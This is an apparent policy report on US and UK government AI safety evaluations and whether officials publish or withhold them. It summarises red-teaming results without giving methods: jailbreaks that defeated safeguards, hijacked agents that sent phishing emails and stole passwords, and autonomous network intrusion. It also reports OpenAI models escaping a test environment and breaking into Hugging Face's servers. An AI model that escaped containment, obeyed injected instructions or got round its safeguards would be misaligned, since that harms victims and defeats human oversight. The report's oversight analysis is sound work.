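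Officials also worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people. They gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly when the researchers expressed it in words, and hardly at all when they gave a numerical range.

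The experiments suggest that British intelligence analysts would lose little trust by giving numerical ranges. However, van der Bles and colleagues mostly tested uncertainty about present facts, and a forecast of ecosystem collapse is much less certain. The government could easily print the ranges from its probability yardstick beside the phrases in every assessment it publishes.

### Panic and false alarms

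Field research on disasters has found little of the panic that officials fear. Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying the subject in the 1950s, found that people in danger usually look for information, help each other and leave in a fairly orderly way. In interviews published by John Drury and colleagues in 2009, 21 survivors of 11 emergencies described far more cooperation than selfishness. The sample was small, and survivors may prefer to remember themselves as helpful, but researchers using other methods have reached similar conclusions about many disasters.

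People can react in ways that cause trouble even without panicking. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the reactor to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the area. The worry in 2011 about blocked roads out of Tokyo therefore had some basis. However, officials and the plant's owner had given contradictory accounts of the Three Mile Island accident for two days before the governor's advice, so many of those who left may have been reacting to the confusion as much as to the advice.

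Shortages are the best example of publicity making a problem worse. In September 2021, ITV reported that BP had told the British government it would have to restrict fuel deliveries because it was short of lorry drivers. Within days, motorists had emptied thousands of petrol pumps, though the country had plenty of fuel. Each motorist was acting sensibly, because anyone who waited might find none left. A government therefore has a fair reason to delay this kind of news until it can say what it is doing about the shortage. That reason hardly applies to a warning about flooding in 2050, because preparing early doesn't make a flood worse.

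Repeated false alarms also do some harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. In 2009 they reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths from a tornado. People seem to take less notice of warnings where false alarms have been common. A government that published every extreme scenario without its probability could have the same problem. Including the probabilities would help, and would do much less harm than withholding the document.

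### Messages about AI risk

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and disinformation. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

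This result weakens one argument for playing down the worst findings. It is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a government evaluation, because participants read media headlines rather than an official judgement about a particular model they might be using at work. An official finding could also have commercial effects that an online experiment can't reproduce, such as customers dropping the model or investors selling the company's shares. Those effects would not be panic, and if the finding was accurate, some of them would be the reason for publishing it.

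### Where the results agree and conflict

The experiments and the field research both suggest that officials overestimate how badly the public takes bad news, but they differ on how it affects trust. Participants in a vaccine experiment trusted the authorities more after one frank message, while people who live with tornado warnings seem to trust them less after many false alarms. Both findings can be true, since an honest admission differs from a warning that turns out wrong. But governments that publish more warnings will also publish more that do not come true, so the trust they gain at first may not last.

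The evidence on experts conflicts more sharply. Laboratory experiments found that watching people makes them conform, interviews in Whitehall found little effect, and the central bank's transcripts showed both conformity and better preparation. The transcripts deserve the most weight because they record what people did before and after a change they had not expected. But interest rates are an unusually safe subject, because committee members had secure jobs and knew that the public would eventually see how the economy turned out. An analyst writing about a catastrophe that may never happen has less protection and may never be proved right.

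In surveys, scientists report pressure from managers and ministers. Voting studies find that ministers gain few votes from preparing for disasters, which gives them little reason to welcome a document that calls for preparation. Together, these findings make it plausible that governments withhold risk assessments fairly often, though no survey has measured how many finished assessments they hold back. An auditor could find out by drawing a random sample of the assessments a government had commissioned and checking what happened to each.

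## The United States stops publishing its AI evaluations

An audit of that kind in the United States should find a report on an AI exercise from October 2024. Testers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards. They wrote up the results, but the government never published them. The government has since tested dozens of AI models and published a few reports, mostly on Chinese models. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the government's testers to stop publishing.

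### The unpublished red-teaming report

The exercise was a form of red-teaming, in which people play attackers to find a system's weaknesses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, ran it with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 entrants tried, for instance, to make a meal planner give harmful advice or a film guide reveal spoilers.

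The organisers chose the Arlington testers from the 30 highest scorers and gave them products that four companies had volunteered. The testers had to look for weaknesses and judge whether NIST's guidelines on the risks of generative AI helped to find them.

WIRED revealed in August 2025 that the results had never been published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises the investigation, the products tested included Meta's Llama language model and a tool that makes video avatars. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Some categories in NIST's guidelines turned out to be too vague to use.

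These dangers are modest compared with a pandemic or a reactor accident. Company representatives also attended, so the developers could fix what the testers found. But thousands of other businesses use Llama, and they had no way to know that its safeguards were weak in some languages.

There is good evidence that the testers finished the report. A participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025), on a Williams College website, that "the report we wrote" never came out. The participant dated this to January 2025 and added "draw your own conclusions". Kennedy and colleagues published their account a year after the exercise, but it omits the Arlington results and calls the government partner "undisclosed".

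The evidence about motive is much weaker, because it comes from people WIRED did not name. Several of them said officials held the report back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, Biden officials probably made the decision, perhaps before anyone on the new team had asked them to. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden.

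The Trump administration has not published the report either, although its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for this kind of testing. In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its guidelines, along with references to diversity. This lends some support to one participant's suspicion that officials disliked the report's subject matter. NIST may also have wanted to avoid publishing criticism of its own guidelines. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

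### What CAISI published

CAISI, the government's main AI testing office, is part of NIST. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In November and December that year, it and its British counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the Claude evaluation, the US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and most of them worked.

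The Trump administration renamed the office in June 2025 and gave it a new task. Its Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains. CAISI published at least three:

| Published | Chinese models tested | Main conclusion | Result in the Chinese models' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January |
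| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones | Highest score on one of the two maths tests |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models | Cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven tests |

For the first report, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. It also used the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, and exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared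 with 8% for the American models.

The second report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, also tested the model on politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but its answers in English agreed with only 7%.

The third report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, explains how CAISI combined its results. CAISI assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, then calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. On the resulting scale, 200 more points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about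 a 93% chance.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, giving equal weight to five subjects in which the model's performance varied a lot. V4 Pro was close to the American models in maths and science, but solved an estimated 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An estimate based mainly on maths would show a much shorter gap, though hacking ability matters more for national security.

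The testing looks careful. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported results that favoured the Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower cost. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the 2025 report that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He was using safety tests to promote an industry, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to do with its reactor study.

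CAISI also published general research on AI security, including NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But after the office changed its name, all its known published evaluations of individual models were of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison.

### How many evaluations stayed private

CAISI said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a NIST announcement dated 5 May 2026, that it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on unreleased models. It did not name the models. In context, "such evaluations" seems to mean tests done under agreements with developers, and the agreements that CAISI had announced were all with American companies, so the three Chinese reports probably don't count towards the 40.

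If the total includes the office's work under Biden, the two joint reports from 2024 would make up at most 5% of it. If the Chinese reports count, CAISI had published about one in eight of its evaluations. It may have published a few others, but it clearly kept most of its results private.

Some of CAISI's findings reached the public through the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Government testing made the product safer in this case, but companies have more reason to describe weaknesses they have fixed than ones they have not.

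There are also innocent reasons not to publish. Some of the 40 evaluations may have been quick checks, and outsiders hardly need a report on a model they can't use. But a hospital choosing between American models cannot find out which ones CAISI has tested. As in Dye's disclosure model, this uncertainty protects a developer whose model did badly.

### From new agreements to a reported halt

The May announcement covered new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

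Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* relays a Reuters report that the link led to an error message. The link later redirected to CAISI's main page. The reason was unclear, and the deletion does not show that anyone had cancelled the agreements. But it removed the official source for the figure of more than 40 evaluations, although copies survive.

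On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing.

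The order does not name CAISI or direct it to stop publishing. The only tests it classifies are assessments of cyber abilities, which officials may share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not classify tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The article, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises, relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. At the time, concern was growing that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

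The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction. The next day, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) repeated the claim, but it summarized another outlet's reporting and does not independently confirm it.

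Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina senator from the president's Republican Party, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June. He agreed that powerful models raised serious security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise. But he still asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

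The reported instruction did not break any promise to the public. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency. Officials had published evaluations at their own discretion and were free to stop.

### The framework that companies could hear about

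Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official told reporters two days later that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported on 4 August that the White House was about to brief AI companies, and noted that any company left out would struggle to decide whether to take part. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

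The framework sets rules for testing rather than assessing risk, so withholding it does not directly hide any findings. But the rules might show how the government chooses which models to examine and whether it intends to publish anything about those models.

The evaluations also seemed more important after 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company suspended worldwide access to its two most advanced models within 90 minutes, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A government willing to use export controls this way has a greater duty to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous.

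Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked the court to speed up the process, because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

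The first reply came quickly, with the White House science office releasing 132 pages by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted, apart from the names of two senior technology officials involved in the discussions.

That month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known website that covers AI disputes, describes the government's list of what it withheld:

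| Records | Pages | Legal grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security (Exemption 1), a cybersecurity law (Exemption 3), and internal advice and privilege (Exemption 5) |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal advice and privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law and confidential business information (Exemption 4) |

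The government has a decent case for withholding the messages. They name organisations that receive powerful models before anyone else, so publishing the names would show spies where to try to steal the models. The government says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. The draft order is also fairly ordinary internal advice.

The case for withholding the whole framework is much weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified material, and an official described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later, which American rules allow in some circumstances even after a request arrives. Exemption 5 is meant for internal deliberation, but officials had finished the framework and arranged to brief companies on it. A voluntary scheme can hardly work unless companies know its terms, and the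 government released none of the text. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives the centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

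Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then filled in.

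Weak leadership and departing staff could partly explain the lack of reports. But CAISI was never large, and it still published its Kimi report five weeks after the model came out. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

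### The security case for secrecy

Even a short, accurate conclusion can help an attacker. Suppose testers find that one model can break into a well-defended network unaided while its rivals fail. If they publish this, criminals learn which model to use and foreign spies learn which one to steal. Both also learn that such an attack is possible, which saves them from wasting time on methods that don't work. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't add safeguards to the copies people already have, so attackers could benefit from the announcement for years.

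Test scores can also reveal secrets. The government has unpublished knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons, including which steps are hardest. Even if the test questions stayed secret, a model's scores on each step could show an enemy what the government thinks the main obstacles are. Developers who knew the exact threshold for a "covered frontier model" could also train a model to score just below it and avoid a review.

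Another argument for withholding evaluations is that CAISI depends on companies' goodwill, since no law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model. If damaging reports drove developers away, as can happen in Herresthal's model, the government would know less about the most dangerous models, and so would the public in the long run. The executive order promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure protections, seemingly because of this worry.

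A pause can also be sensible while a government decides what is safe to publish. AI models had become much better at hacking by spring 2026, and rules that had worked for weaker models might no longer have been enough.

### Separating conclusions from methods

These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not every conclusion. CAISI had already separated the two in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave the model's scores on two tests without releasing their tasks. It could likewise report broad findings about biological weapons without giving scores for each step.

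The 2025 report is an even more awkward precedent for defenders of secrecy. In it, CAISI publicly reported that a common jailbreak defeated the safeguards of a DeepSeek model that anyone could download. DeepSeek could not repair the copies people already had. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a weakness before the government announces it, so publishing that weakness would usually be safer. Evidently the government thought that warning users justified the small amount of help it gave attackers. A defender can fairly reply that the best American models are more capable, so a weakness in their safeguards is more dangerous.

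The evidence on cooperation is mildly encouraging. Anthropic kept its testing agreement after the 2024 report on jailbreaks, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. Companies also sometimes publish alarming findings about their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks, and two independent groups it had invited to investigate published their own analysis the same day.

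These examples don't prove that developers would accept regular government reports. OpenAI chose to publish after a serious incident, and Anthropic may have been comfortable with the 2024 report because many other models had the same weakness. But companies are now less free to refuse testing than the word "voluntary" suggests, because seeing the Commerce Department shut off access to Anthropic's models gave developers a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

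If the government publishes its conclusions but keeps its tests secret, outsiders can't fully check the conclusions and have to trust the testers. Trusting them would be harder if they answered, even informally, to a White House that wants the industry to grow. Still, publishing a brief conclusion would be more useful than publishing nothing.

### What is known and what is alleged

The events involve several forms of withholding, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

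| What happened | Form of withholding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 report never came out | Suppression, if the reported motive is right | A participant confirms that it was never published; the motive comes from unnamed sources |
| The May announcement disappeared | Removal of information already released | The dead link and surviving copies; no known reason |
| CAISI's evaluations stopped appearing | Ending a series | The Associated Press reports the halt; the instruction comes from unnamed sources |
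| The framework stayed secret | Briefing a few people in confidence | The government's own letter and list of withheld records |

The motive for the June instruction is the hardest part to judge. The reports that CAISI had been publishing since 2025 were about Chinese models and mostly made American ones look good, so stopping them was not an obvious way to protect American AI companies from bad publicity. Budd, who wanted American companies to win, asked for the reports to continue.

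Security concerns are a better explanation, since the sources described the instruction as a pause while the government carried out an order on cybersecurity. However, officials had finished the framework by 1 August, and in November the Associated Press found no sign that publication had resumed. The reported pause also seems to have covered all of CAISI's model reports, although the order classified only the assessment of cyber abilities. Rivalry between agencies could explain both facts, because officials who had just taken over some of CAISI's work might not want CAISI to keep publishing its own evaluations. The evidence for that explanation comes from the same unnamed sources.

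Protecting the industry is a more plausible reason for the earlier silence about American models, which began well before June 2026. CAISI had instructions to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and companies may have insisted on privacy as a condition of access. Nobody outside knows how much each of these mattered. If it turned out that CAISI had a report on an American model ready in June, the case that the halt protected an American company would be much stronger.

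## What Britain, the European Union and international bodies publish about AI risk

On 1 December 2026, while American officials were refusing to release their testing framework, Britain's AISI reported that two American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into the hardest test network it had ever built. No law required AISI to publish this. The European Union and California have laws on AI risk reporting, but these mostly require developers to report to officials, who can keep most of what they learn private.

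### AISI's legal status

Ministers set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 without an Act of Parliament. It still describes itself online as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that seems to be out of date. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and a parliamentary report from September refers to "the then" department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works jointly in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If AISI has moved to the new department too, it is, like its American counterpart CAISI, part of a ministry that exists largely to promote business.

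AISI is part of a government department, so the department appoints its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and they answer to its ministers. Parliament has no vote on their appointment, and no law protects a director who publishes something ministers dislike.

Ministers can also change what AISI works on. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

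The government had earlier promised to give AISI a basis in law, saying this would strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked in July 2025 about giving AISI statutory powers, the minister began by stating the government's view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). AISI still has no such powers. It can't compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

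The Joint Committee on Human Rights was one of two parliamentary committees that took up the legal gaps in autumn 2026. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security, but found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have the "teeth" to enforce the rules. AISI does not have that role now. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its bill would not necessarily require AISI to publish anything.

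The second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, dealt with AISI more directly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI's work but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. They said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in British law, including no powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no independent checks on companies' safety claims.

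The same MPs had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. The committee's chair complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had left a July request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. AISI did give evidence in public on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The delay shows how little Parliament can do to hurry a body it did not create, though it hardly amounts to suppression.

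### What AISI publishes and what it holds back

In a February 2024 paper, AISI said it would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential, because developers could use them to game the tests. It would also leave out information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. Preventing developers from gaming the tests is a sound reason for confidentiality, but "sensitive" is so broad that it could cover a result that embarrasses a company or a minister.

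The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are broad, are not legally binding and contain no timetable for releasing test results. The detailed terms on which companies hand over unreleased models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may ask for changes to a report, delay it or veto it.

AISI was cautious at first about what it published. In May 2024 it released results for five leading models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but did not say which companies had made them. By the end of its first year, it had evaluated 16 models but had published an evaluation of only one named model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart.

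AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* took a similar approach. Computer Weekly reported that the testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, though some systems were much better protected than others. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from minutes to hours. AISI did not name the two models, which is frustrating for a business choosing between them, but naming the weaker one would also have shown attackers which one to target.

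More recently AISI has named models, which lets outsiders compare its findings with those of other governments. In a study of hacking ability, it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like the best closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall and found it especially weak at hacking, so readers would expect AISI to find a longer gap. The two offices used different tests and measured the gap differently, so both could be right. But someone who read only the American report would be more confident of the American lead than the evidence justifies.

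### The December report on OpenAI's models

For the December report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's security design had been reviewed and that it had "no intentionally planted route to compromise". Most hacking tests contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but in this one the models had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about.

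GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. In a blog post published with the report, AISI put the median cost at $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI was frank about the test's limits. It reported that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the setup had given the models extra access at the start.

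The report's abstract does not describe the attack route, the prompts or the software flaws the models found, which are the details an attacker would want most. It credits a team rather than individual authors, which should reduce the problem in Prat's model, where experts slant their advice to protect their reputations.

The results also don't show how hard it would be for a criminal to misuse the public version of the models, because the test was run with the safeguards off. Ordinary users, such as a company deciding how worried to be, need to know this as well as what the models can do, which the test did measure.

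Even so, the published conclusion was useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. Defenders of secrecy would withhold this kind of finding. It is too early to know whether publishing it helped any criminals or spies, but any extra help was probably small, because OpenAI had already given both models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk.

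That rating also makes the report a weak test of AISI's independence, because AISI's finding agreed with the developer's own assessment. It would be much harder for AISI to report that a model was more dangerous than its developer admitted, since the company could then refuse to let AISI test its next model.

### Does anything oblige AISI to publish?

AISI has to answer FOI requests because it is part of a government department. Australia's Office of National Intelligence, by contrast, is entirely exempt from that country's FOI law. But several exemptions could still block a request to AISI. Officials must weigh the public interest before they use section 43, which protects commercial interests, or section 22A, which protects unfinished research intended for publication. Section 41, which covers information a company supplied in confidence, is an absolute exemption, although courts consider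 the public interest when they decide whether a confidence deserves protection. The absolute exemption for intelligence material could easily cover joint work on hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency.

FOI law can therefore sometimes force AISI to release a document, but nothing requires it to publish an evaluation unprompted or by a set date. AISI publishes evaluations voluntarily, and ministers could end that practice, as American officials reportedly did in June.

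British ministers currently want warnings about AI risk to be public. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter on the growing risks, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and both AISI and the Prime Minister's Office put it online the next day, whereas the main report on Exercise Cygnus took more than three years to be published.

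The letter also supported what Burnham announced that afternoon. Like the Australian climate assessment that appeared three days before a new emissions target, it was bad news that helped the government make its case. Its quick release shows that a government can clear an alarming AI assessment in a day, but a government might not act as quickly if the assessment undermined its policy.

### The Manchester Compact

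Burnham announced a plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to settle during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". Two concern disclosure. Developers would share what they know and report incidents promptly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks, and outside experts could check how well developers control those risks. The other two are that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good.

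The wording puts clear duties on developers but not on governments. It does not specify who should tell the public, how soon, or whether a government that tests a model must publish its findings. A country could keep all its own evaluations secret and still argue that it was complying, as long as its companies were open. Before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, AISI is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion, which may fill some of these gaps.

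The timetable is slow for a fast-moving subject. Burnham wants G20 members to agree at their November 2027 summit, though he accepts that governments may need safeguards before then, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. On 20 November the government had answered the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing regulators. Britain doesn't need anyone else's agreement to set rules for what its own institute, AISI, publishes. There is some logic in waiting to legislate for developers, since most of the leading ones are American or Chinese and a British law might push them to withhold their models from AISI.

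### What developers must report in Europe and California

Incident reporting is the part of disclosure where Britain has most obviously fallen behind. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The European Union and California already have reporting rules, though the two sets of rules differ considerably.

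The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

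A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends three main things to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

- its safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits risks, within five business days of adopting it
- a report on each model by the time it goes on sale in the EU, with the test results and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable (the full report may sometimes follow up to 15 business days later)
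- reports of serious incidents, within two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The AI Office gets the first two almost unredacted, but developers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. These summaries can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the developers' safeguards. The Act also requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

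The Commission itself has to publish very little. The Act requires it to maintain a public list of the models with systemic risk. It can also demand access to a model and test it, a power that AISI lacks, but it doesn't have to publish the results. Anyone in the EU can request the Commission's documents and challenge a refusal before the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. Officials can withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours release. If release would harm public security, they can refuse without considering the public interest in disclosure.

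California relies more on direct publication. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and whether outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, which readers of Britain's 14-page ecosystem assessment could not.

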